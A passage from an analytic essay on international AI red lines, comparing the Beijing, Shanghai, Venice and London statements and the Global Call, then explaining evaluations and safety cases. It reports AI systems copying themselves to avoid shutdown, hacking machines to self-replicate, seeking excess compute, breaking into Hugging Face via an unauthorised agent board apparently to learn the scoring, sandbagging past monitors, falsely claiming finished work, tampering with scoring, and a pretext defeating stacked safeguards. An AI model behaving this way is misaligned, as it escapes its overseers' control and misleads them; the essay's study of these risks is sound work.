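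Short summaries of the Beijing text tend to lose these details. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists want a ban on developing any AI that can deceive its makers, seek power, or copy and improve itself on its own. This wording forbids the ability to seek power, whereas the Beijing text forbids the action, and it omits the qualifiers "unduly" and "consistently". An official who read only the summary would think the scientists had asked for much stricter limits than they did.

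### From Beijing to London

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 concentrated on deception and loss of control, which earlier statements had described as mostly future dangers. According to *Special Edition*, the Shanghai statement says that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

The demand for red lines also changed in Shanghai. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* summarises it as "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These lines are about behaviour and outsiders must be able to check them, whereas most of the Beijing lines were about what systems can do or make possible.

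The signatories also asked for systems that are "safe by design", meaning that developers plan for safety from the beginning instead of adding it to a finished model. According to the OECD.AI essay, developers can't trace why today's language models produce a particular output, which makes it very hard to give high-confidence assurances about what the models will never do. A verifiable limit on behaviour may therefore need a different kind of system, one built to be checked. For software in general, Russell and his colleagues call formal proof the "gold standard", though they accept other approaches.

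By the London meeting in April 2026, the focus had shifted to misuse by non-state actors. Loss of control appears only near the end of the statement, as one of the broader risks ahead. The signatories write that frontier systems can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, so it would have made little sense to repeat that no system should have such abilities. Instead, the text that Tsinghua AIR published asks governments and developers to jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reaches one would undergo testing before release, and its developer would delay wider access where necessary.

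In the Venice statement's terms, this is an early-warning threshold with no red line above it. The biological part of the London text is similar. It says that until broader defences mature, only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have access to the most dangerous capabilities and datasets. The Beijing signatories wanted to prevent any AI system from having certain abilities, but two years later they, or at least their successors, were trying to decide who may use them.

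The London text is firmer in one respect, since it calls for the thresholds to be fixed in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The American government chose a voluntary approach soon afterwards. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that President Trump asked developers, in an executive order in early June, to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Developers may decline both the testing and the delay.

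The meaning of "legal compact" is less clear. The English word "compact" could mean a treaty between states. The Chinese version uses *qiyue*, an ordinary word for a contract, which would also suit an agreement between a government and a company.

### A campaign without a list

The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, between the Shanghai and London meetings. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Russell's Berkeley centre ran the campaign. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 people and 70 organisations among the first signatories, and the campaign's website now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations.

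All four IDAIS convenors signed. So did employees of companies not on the IDAIS lists, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation, which goes further than its chief executive's personal signature in Beijing.

The short text urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It doesn't say what the red lines should be, and the organisers explain that they endorse no specific ones because the definitions have to come out of talks between scientists and diplomats. Leaving the lines undefined also has a tactical advantage, because a former president and a computer scientist can both sign the demand without first agreeing on what a word like "unduly"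 means.

The website does give ten examples. Six are limits on use:

- letting AI decide on a nuclear launch
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- passing AI off as a human being
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation involving children
- persuasion beyond the level of human experts, aimed at large populations

The other four are listed as behaviours. Three correspond to Beijing lines, on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and self-replication. The fourth would prohibit any system that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it. Although listed as behaviours, all four are duties on developers, and they take effect at different stages. The shutdown example forbids development, while the weapons example forbids only deployment, so a laboratory could still build the system and keep it.

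The organisers can cite existing agreement on some of the limits on use. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Agreement on autonomous weapons is only partial. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes growing support for prohibiting those that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting all others, but says that which weapons belong in which group "remains subject to debate".

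The organisers' plan was more modest than their demand. By the end of 2026, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing states launching them. Even complete success would only have started talks, without producing an operational red line. In Barbados in late November 2026, Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

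### Where the lists overlap

| Subject | IDAIS, Beijing 2024 | World Economic Forum examples | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* examples | London 2026, text from Tsinghua AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | Both, without human approval and assistance | Copying only | Copying or significant improvement, without human authorisation | – |
| Power seeking | "Undue" gains | – | – | – |
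| Weapons of mass destruction | Substantial help with design | Help to malicious actors | Deployment of systems that help | Biological only: vetted users |
| Cyberattacks | Autonomous attacks with serious losses | Any unauthorised break-in | Uncontrolled release of dangerous agents | Thresholds for testing and delay |
| Misleading developers or regulators | Consistent deception about the other lines | – | – | – |
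| Shutdown | – | – | Must always be possible | – |
| Physical force | – | No attacks on humans, with a possible military exception | No killing without human control; no AI control of nuclear launch | – |
| Posing as a human | – | Prohibited | Prohibited | – |
| Surveillance | – | Unauthorised monitoring | Mass surveillance, social scoring | – |
| Children; mass persuasion | – | – | Both | – |
| Defamation, privacy, discrimination | – | All three | – | – |

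Only weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks appear in all four columns, and even there the texts prohibit different things. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, argues that policymakers in very different political systems keep returning to the same four dangers, the first being cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They probably do agree on which dangers matter, but that doesn't mean they agree on what to prohibit. For example, two governments can both worry about cyberattacks while one wants to ban the capability and the other wants to keep it for itself.

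The Global Call's organisers also report convergence, saying that six workshops in five countries "independently" arrived at the same six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is too strong, since the same campaign convened all of them. One of these workshops led to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), whose longer list adds AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

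Later lists of examples no longer include power seeking or the deception of developers. These two worry many researchers most and are perhaps the hardest to explain to a minister. They also do badly on the criteria that Russell and his colleagues set for a good red line, because gaining power isn't clearly defined and few voters would recognise the manipulation of a safety test as an obvious outrage. By contrast, the purpose of the weapons line is obvious to everyone, but its boundaries are unclear, and it can't be universal while some states keep nuclear arsenals.

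Russell and his colleagues also argue that a red line will improve safety engineering only if complying with it takes real work, well beyond a simple filter on what the model says. This requirement often conflicts with clarity. The rule against posing as a human is one of the easiest to state, but a company could satisfy much of it with a notice at the top of the chat window. Preventing a model from ever helping with a nerve agent would take years of engineering, and nobody can say exactly what counts as help.

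### Objections

The United States, the most powerful opponent, objects to international limits on AI in principle. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the case more calmly at the Security Council the next day. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate by sharing best practices.

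Supporters of red lines can answer that they don't need a world regulator. Each country could enforce the shared limits through its own authorities, which isn't far from what Kratsios wants. The Beijing text weakens this answer because it would open global markets only to countries whose rules pass an international audit, and Trump could fairly call that a global scheme. A narrower proposal that sets a clear limit on use and comes from an American company might suit Washington better. At the same Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons.

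A practical objection is that bans on abilities would also stop useful work. A system that can design a pathogen, for example, may also help to design a vaccine. There is also a commercial objection, since a treaty that forbids an ability would keep companies from selling it, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want AI development to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The London signatories largely accept the point about research, which is why they would restrict access to an ability rather than ban it. Safety would then depend entirely on access controls, and open-weight models have none. For those models, the London text proposes only filtering dangerous biological material out of the training data, which it admits is not a durable solution by itself.

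Some people also fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now, or from who benefits from it. Many governments have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes consultations before one international AI meeting that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. At the General Assembly, the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke mainly about the danger that AI's benefits would be spread unevenly.

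The Beijing list does not address this, because all five of its lines concern extreme risks. The Global Call addresses it better. Its text mentions mass unemployment and human rights violations, its examples cover children and surveillance, and its signatories include Kate Crawford, a scholar best known for her work on the social harms of AI today. But a longer list is harder to agree on. The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator among states, and some governments that would have signed a ban on AI-designed plagues will not sign if the list also bans mass surveillance.

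Any list of red lines will also become outdated. The Beijing signatories called theirs "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings. By April 2026, participants at the London meeting were treating advanced cyber abilities as something that already existed and had to be managed, and the Global Call had added dangers, such as mass persuasion, that the Beijing list had left out. Limits on ability probably become outdated fastest, because AI systems gain the abilities they prohibit. Limits on effects last longer, because a mass-casualty attack will be just as unacceptable in ten years, whatever kind of system helped to plan it.

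The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general prohibition with lists of named chemicals that its members can amend. A similar arrangement could work for AI if a body of experts had the authority to update the details. The Global Call's organisers note that the organisation overseeing the convention has already begun to list ways AI could assist with chemical weapons. They also want any AI treaty to appoint an independent body to oversee it, which would be well suited to maintaining such lists.

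The oldest complaint about red lines is that they are too vague to enforce. When the Venice statement came out, Futurism called it "relatively vague" on what the risks are and how they might come about. Supporters concede much of this. The OECD.AI essay says that nobody can test or enforce a line without a precise definition. It proposes that experts first describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then work through the cases in between until the remaining doubt is negligible. For power seeking, the acceptable example might be an agent that rents servers on request, and the unacceptable one an agent that hides money from its owner.

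Courts gave meaning to words like "reasonable" in roughly this way, over generations. States would have to do it faster and without a common court. They would also disagree for reasons unrelated to wording. Dong, of Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that it would be naive to expect verification to take politics out of technology, and gives the placement of red lines as an example. A country that leads in cyberattack will want a wide acceptable zone.

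Even when a red line is perfectly clear, developers might be unable to show that they respect it. The OECD.AI essay concludes that the makers of current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a given line. Russell does not see this as a reason to relax the rule. At the launch of the Global Call, he told reporters that developers "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", according to The Verge Today. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at most kinds of thinking. He compared its developers to those of nuclear power. His reasoning is sound if the danger is as great as he believes, but it turns a short list of prohibitions into something close to a halt on the most advanced systems. Many signatories may not have read the Call that way.

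## How a red line becomes a test, and what tests show

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists who drew up the five red lines called for tests to be developed before there was "a meaningful risk" of any system crossing them. Nine months later, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had already crossed the line on self-copying. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models for the same danger and reported the lowest level of risk. Both findings could be right, because the testers had used different tests for self-copying.

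### From a sentence to a measurement

The red line on cyberattacks rules out any system that can carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself. Nobody can test for that ability directly without a real victim. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends working step by step from a general worry to a question that a test can answer.

The chain starts with a threat scenario, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines as a detailed description of how someone could use AI capabilities to cause harm. Suppose a small criminal gang with no skilled hacker tells an AI agent to shut down a hospital group's network so that the gang can demand a ransom. The tester asks which capability the gang would need from the agent, perhaps the ability to spread from one computer to the next without alerting the security software. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*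 gives a similar example of a dangerous level of skill. The tester then builds a simulated network, runs the agent in it and records how far it gets. Finally, a regulator or company decides which result calls for a response and what the response will be.

Each step loses some of the original meaning. The gang may be the wrong attacker to worry about, the simulated network may be easier to attack than a hospital's, and the score doesn't measure financial losses. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the thresholds can also be abstract, and may rest on a word such as "meaningfully", which is as vague as "substantially" in the Beijing text. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought the problem had no clean solution, because making a line more concrete also disconnects it from the danger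 that motivated it.

Loss-of-control scenarios differ because they may not involve a criminal. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the risk of self-copying into the environment the system runs in, the source of the threat (a badly specified goal, for example) and the capability required. Most published tests measure only the capability.

A regulator could in principle limit risk directly, for example to one chance in a million per year of a disaster that kills a thousand people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) looks at how other industries use such limits and finds that AI companies have defined theirs by what models can do. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but someone still has to judge how a model's test score relates to the chance of a disaster.

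*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists pauses in deployment and stronger information security as typical responses in company policies. The Venice signatories also wanted states to agree on "tripwires", but didn't define the term. It usually means an event, agreed in advance, that triggers a response without further debate. A tripwire can be a test score or something nobody was testing for, such as an agent turning up on an outside company's computers.

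### Why the threshold lies below the line

In Venice, IDAIS proposed early-warning thresholds, which *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) calls yellow lines. These thresholds have to lie below the red lines because developers test their models only at intervals, and the models improve between tests.

Suppose a regulator measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, and sets the red line at 40 hours. If that length doubles every 4 months and the regulator tests every 6 months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. An agent that manages 14-hour tasks today could therefore reach 40 hours just before the next test, so the stricter checks have to begin at about 14 hours.

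That assumes the measurement is exact. If an agent's true level could be twice what the test shows, a measured 7 hours might really be 14, and the threshold drops to 7. More frequent testing raises it again:

| Time between tests | Possible growth | Threshold, exact measurement | Threshold, if the true level may be double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 24 hours | 12 hours |
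| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 34 hours | 17 hours |

The developer also needs time to respond. If new safeguards take two months to build, the regulator has to allow for eight months of growth instead of six. Capability can grow fourfold in that time, so the thresholds in the top row fall to 10 hours and 5 hours.

All of these figures depend on the doubling time. If the regulator had assumed 7 months, it would have set the threshold at 22 hours. With a true doubling time of 4 months, an agent just below that threshold could reach 62 hours before its next test. A regulator could realistically make this mistake. A February 2026 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory still cited a doubling time of about 7 months for AI agents' tasks in general, while the UK AI Security Institute has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

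Testing more often would correct for rapid growth in abilities but not for a sudden jump. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that early warning relies on lesser abilities appearing before dangerous ones. A new training method might produce both at once, leaving no warning period.

### Copying

In the Fudan experiment, reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software for running commands on a computer. They told each system to start a working copy of itself on the same machine and then did not intervene. Over ten trials each, Meta's model succeeded five times and Alibaba's nine. Neither refused the task. In one failed run, the system shut down its own model while trying to clear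 a conflict between programs.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, repeated the test with 32 models, and 11 of them succeeded. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. In another scenario, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself elsewhere without being asked.

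In these tests, the system already had its own model files and access to a machine that could run them. A system spreading across the internet would have to obtain both. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, therefore measures four abilities separately: getting hold of the model's files, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running beyond human reach. The best model succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. Every model failed an identity check of the kind banks use. The Institute reasons that a model probably can't spread by itself if it fails some of the necessary tasks, but that passing them all wouldn't prove it can, because it might still fail to combine them.

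Scores have since risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models copy themselves when their instructions don't mention copying. They told each model to keep an online service available. The service was the model itself, and an automatic process kept shutting down its running instances. To escape the shutdowns, the model had to set up a separate installation. Only 7 of 21 model configurations did so, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 70% of runs. Many of the others kept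 adding instances to the installation that was being shut down. All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or 2025. The task had given them control of the computers, so their success shows some initiative but not an ability to break into systems.

Palisade Research, an American group, added hacking to the self-replication test in May 2026. Its agents had to find a security flaw in another computer, get in, transfer the model files and start a working copy. After a single prompt, one small Qwen model from Alibaba went through computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, according to Min's *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, and two Qwen models in 33% and 19%. The best success rate a year earlier was about 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers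 and copy themselves*.

The lower figures for Qwen are more relevant to the red line than Claude's 81%, because Qwen copied itself. Claude's own files aren't public, so Claude installed Qwen, a much weaker model, instead.

Read literally, open-weight models have crossed the half of this red line about copying. The researchers gave the models software for running commands, but that arguably isn't assistance, since every AI agent in ordinary use has such software. They also planted the security flaws and told the agents which machines to attack. The line makes no exception for easy targets, but its signatories were presumably worried about a system that could survive on the internet while people tried to remove it, which nobody has demonstrated. The outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals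 using such agents to automate known attacks.

### Self-improvement

The evidence on the other half of the line comes mostly from the companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

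The same month, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

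These figures describe how the companies divide the work today. Testing the red line would require removing the people and seeing whether the system could still produce a better successor. Neither company has published such an experiment, so no crossing has been shown. A lower share of human involvement wouldn't be enough to show one, since a system might lead most of the research and still stall on a few decisions that only people can make.

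It is also unclear what would count as improvement. One researcher in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D* remarked that almost any AI work includes some optimisation by software. Even the participants who supported red lines for AI research expected them to be hard to implement.

### Power seeking

The red line on power seeking can't be tested as worded, because a tester would need to know which gains in power are undue. Some experiments come close to testing it. Liu and colleagues counted how often a model tried to run more than three instances of the service it was told to keep alive. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80% of runs, taking far more computing power than it needed, but it found the actual escape in only 20%. Whether that counts as seeking power or as poor engineering depends on how one reads "unduly".

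Still, an AI system can break a line on behaviour outside any test, and one clear case is enough. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their cyber skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone's permission. It is hard to think of a reading of "undue" that would exclude this. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, investigated the attack and concluded that its main purpose seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. If so, the agents sought access as a means to a better score, and the Beijing line makes no exception for that.

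### Weapons of mass destruction

The UK AI Security Institute measured uplift by asking non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9).

Readers who mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities will overestimate the effect. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the other group, which is 2.7 times as high and still a substantial increase.

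However, a written plan is only part of the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models or the internet alone. The tasks stood in for the steps of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

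These results are compatible because a model can help a beginner write a good plan without giving them the manual skill to carry it out. In the Institute's internal studies, novices did succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who consulted the model more did better. That correlation could also arise if more diligent participants asked more questions.

The red line covers the ability to "design" weapons, which a trial of laboratory skills measures only indirectly. In 2025 the Institute found that models could retrieve genetic sequences from databases but struggled to assemble them into a complete design for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA common in genetic engineering. In April 2026 the London signatories wrote, in the text on Tsinghua AIR's site, that advanced systems "can modify and design increasingly sophisticated pathogens". They cited no trial comparing experts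 working with and without such systems.

The trial therefore does not show that the red line has been crossed. This is weak reassurance, because the trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025. The line covers all "actors", and a trained virologist might gain much more from a 2026 model.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence has changed fastest for the red line on cyberattacks. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the UK Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By the end of 2025, the best models completed half, and one had solved tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. Models did worse on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. On one range, they often completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two.

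In April 2026 the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows that a model can link many steps, but not that it could do so while security staff were trying to stop it.

The attack on Hugging Face, a real company, lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI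 discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was more autonomous than the red line requires. The line also requires serious losses, and it is uncertain whether the attack caused them, because METR's findings cover the agents' conduct but not the victim's losses. AI systems have arguably crossed this line, though how large a loss has to be is still disputed.

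### Deception

For the red line on deception, testers look mainly for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The UK Institute found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to get past automated monitoring. In its tests of models released up to October 2025, it found no case of a model sandbagging without being told to.

The Institute also tried to build detectors for deliberate mistakes. One kind examines the model's written output, and another looks for signs of deception in its internal activity. On small models, the internal-activity detectors worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the text-based ones got worse as tasks became harder. Both kinds lost accuracy with a larger model on a more complicated task. Genuine and deliberate mistakes can look the same from outside, and models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks.

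Dishonesty can also come from training. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its additional training examples were flawed. A developer who checks data carelessly could cause this by accident.

These experiments show that models can mislead, but no one has yet shown that any model can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines. A clean record is still poor evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate this with honeypots, staged situations where a model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. Testers learn something definite if the model misbehaves, but if it doesn't, it may be safe or it may have recognised the trap.

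### What weakens the tests

During the RepliBench trials, models sometimes noticed that their environment was simulated and then refused to continue. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically doubtful or claimed to have finished work they had never started. Even an open refusal, which involves no deception, lowers the score, so a regulator who sees only the score will underestimate what the model can do.

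Testers can also underestimate a model because they lack skill. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and the next team may get more out of it. To assess the risk of misuse, testers may only need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. That is difficult with an open-weight model, because attackers have the same access as the testers and as much time as they like.

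Testers also have to decide how to count cheating. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, gets another 20 right by tampering with the scoring, and fails the remaining 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the testers discard the affected tasks. The agent would cross an early-warning threshold of 60% under the second and third methods but not the first. Counting cheating as failure is normal in an exam, but for a red line it can hide the most important result, because an agent that can tamper with its own test has shown a skill the test wasn't designed to measure.

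Finally, many tasks are now too short to test current models. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its present tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. In May 2026, it put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Under the invented rule with a red line at 40 hours, that model would already be over the 14-hour threshold, and the regulator could not reliably measure how close it was to the line.

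## How a developer would show that a red line is respected

A regulator that cannot measure how close a model is to a red line can still keep the model off the market until the developer shows that it is safe. The 2024 Venice statement sets out a procedure based on this idea, called a Safety Assurance Framework.

### The Venice procedure

The stricter steps apply only above the early-warning threshold, where the developer submits what IDAIS calls a "high-confidence safety case" and independent auditors check it before release. Once the model is in use, monitoring could include automated assessment of its behaviour, a central database of incidents, and reports on which critical systems have adopted it. The signatories also want automatic checks that run alongside the model and shut it down if someone moves it into a setting that the safety case didn't cover.

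States "should" mandate the tests and audits, but they only "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case. Without that requirement, a developer could release a model even if an auditor reported that a safeguard doesn't work.

The statement also leaves unsettled when a developer must show that its model is safe. Its opening summary asks for a safety case before deployment, but a later passage lets states demand approval before further training. The model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so a safety case due at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

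For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case should also describe the developer's organisation, including its incentives and who is accountable. The signatories also suggest giving AI engineers a personal duty to the public, like that of doctors and lawyers. An engineer with such a duty would have a reason to tell auditors about a safeguard that failed in a trial.

### Who has to prove what

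The Venice procedure puts the burden of proving safety on the developer. Suppose a model passes nine tests of whether it helps with biological weapons, but the experts can't agree on what the tenth result means. The company would have to delay release, whereas it could release the model if the regulator had to prove danger. Inconclusive results are common with frontier models, so this rule would decide many cases before any debate about the evidence.

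It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, because it has the training records and the people who built the model, and it can run experiments that no outsider can. It also earns the profits, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. However, this burden will delay some safe models too, and small companies may struggle with the paperwork. Publishers of open-weight models would find it hardest, since they can't monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers.

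InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, so it is unclear who would judge the proof.

The limits would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

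### A small safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous products later adopted them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The safety case starts with a claim about one system in one use, and an argument divides that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

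In an invented example, a company wants to sell an AI agent that repairs software on its customers' networks. It claims that attempts to use the agent to break into a network without the owner's permission succeed less than once in 100,000 times. It argues that an attack has to get past three safeguards, each of which it tested with 10,000 trial attacks.

| Safeguard | Evidence | A question for the auditor |
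|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses to attack | It agreed 100 times | Were the trial attackers as skilled as real ones? |
| A second model reads the agent's commands and stops attacks | It missed 100 attacks | Can the agent hide what it is doing? |
| A filter blocks connections to other people's networks | It let 100 attacks through | Who can add exceptions? |

Each of the three safeguards fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). The company has apparently more than met its target.

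Now suppose an attacker poses as a security firm with permission to test the network. The agent and the second model, which was trained on similar data, both accept this, and the filter has an exception for security firms. If one attempt in 1,000 uses this trick, the true failure rate is about one in 1,000, because independent failures add only about one in a million. This failure rate is 100 times what the company claimed. With a million attempts a year, there would be about 1,000 break-ins instead of one.

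Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal that the same trick defeats all three. The trick would account for about 10 of each safeguard's 100 failures, and nobody would notice that they were the same 10 attacks. If all three safeguards were tested together, about 10 attacks would get past all of them. An auditor with time for only one experiment should probably ask for the combined test.

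Even one in 1,000 is optimistic, because that figure holds only if attackers rarely think of the trick, and they will all use it once one of them publishes it.

The safety case also assumes that the agent runs only on the company's servers, so the case no longer holds if a thief copies the model. An automatic shutdown check helps only if the thief can't remove it. In other industries, a safety case stays in use from the start of development until the system is retired, so its owners have to revise it when an assumption fails.

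The Beijing line on cyberattacks forbids systems that are *able* to carry out serious attacks alone, but this safety case shows only that safeguards usually stop them. The company could reply that the "system" includes its safeguards, and that the model and safeguards together can't attack anyone. On this reading the company can meet the line, but only as long as nobody separates the model from its safeguards. If "system" means the model alone, the company has to show that the model lacks the ability, which is increasingly hard to argue for the strongest models of 2026.

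### What companies have put in writing

So far, companies have mostly published safety policies, which describe how an organisation manages risk across all its models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three of them, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. The companies said only that they intended to explore outside oversight.

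Anthropic's 2025 policy contained something close to a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the policy's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to "acceptable levels". An auditor would want to know what level of risk counts as acceptable.

Anthropic had promised to pause dangerous development whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy adds public roadmaps and regular risk reports. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the main change as permission to release a potentially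 unsafe model if someone else has done so first. If that is right, Anthropic could change its decision about a model without any new evidence about that model. This may be a sensible reaction to competition, but it is incompatible with a red line, which has to hold whatever rivals do.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law that would require Anthropic and other frontier developers to publish risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

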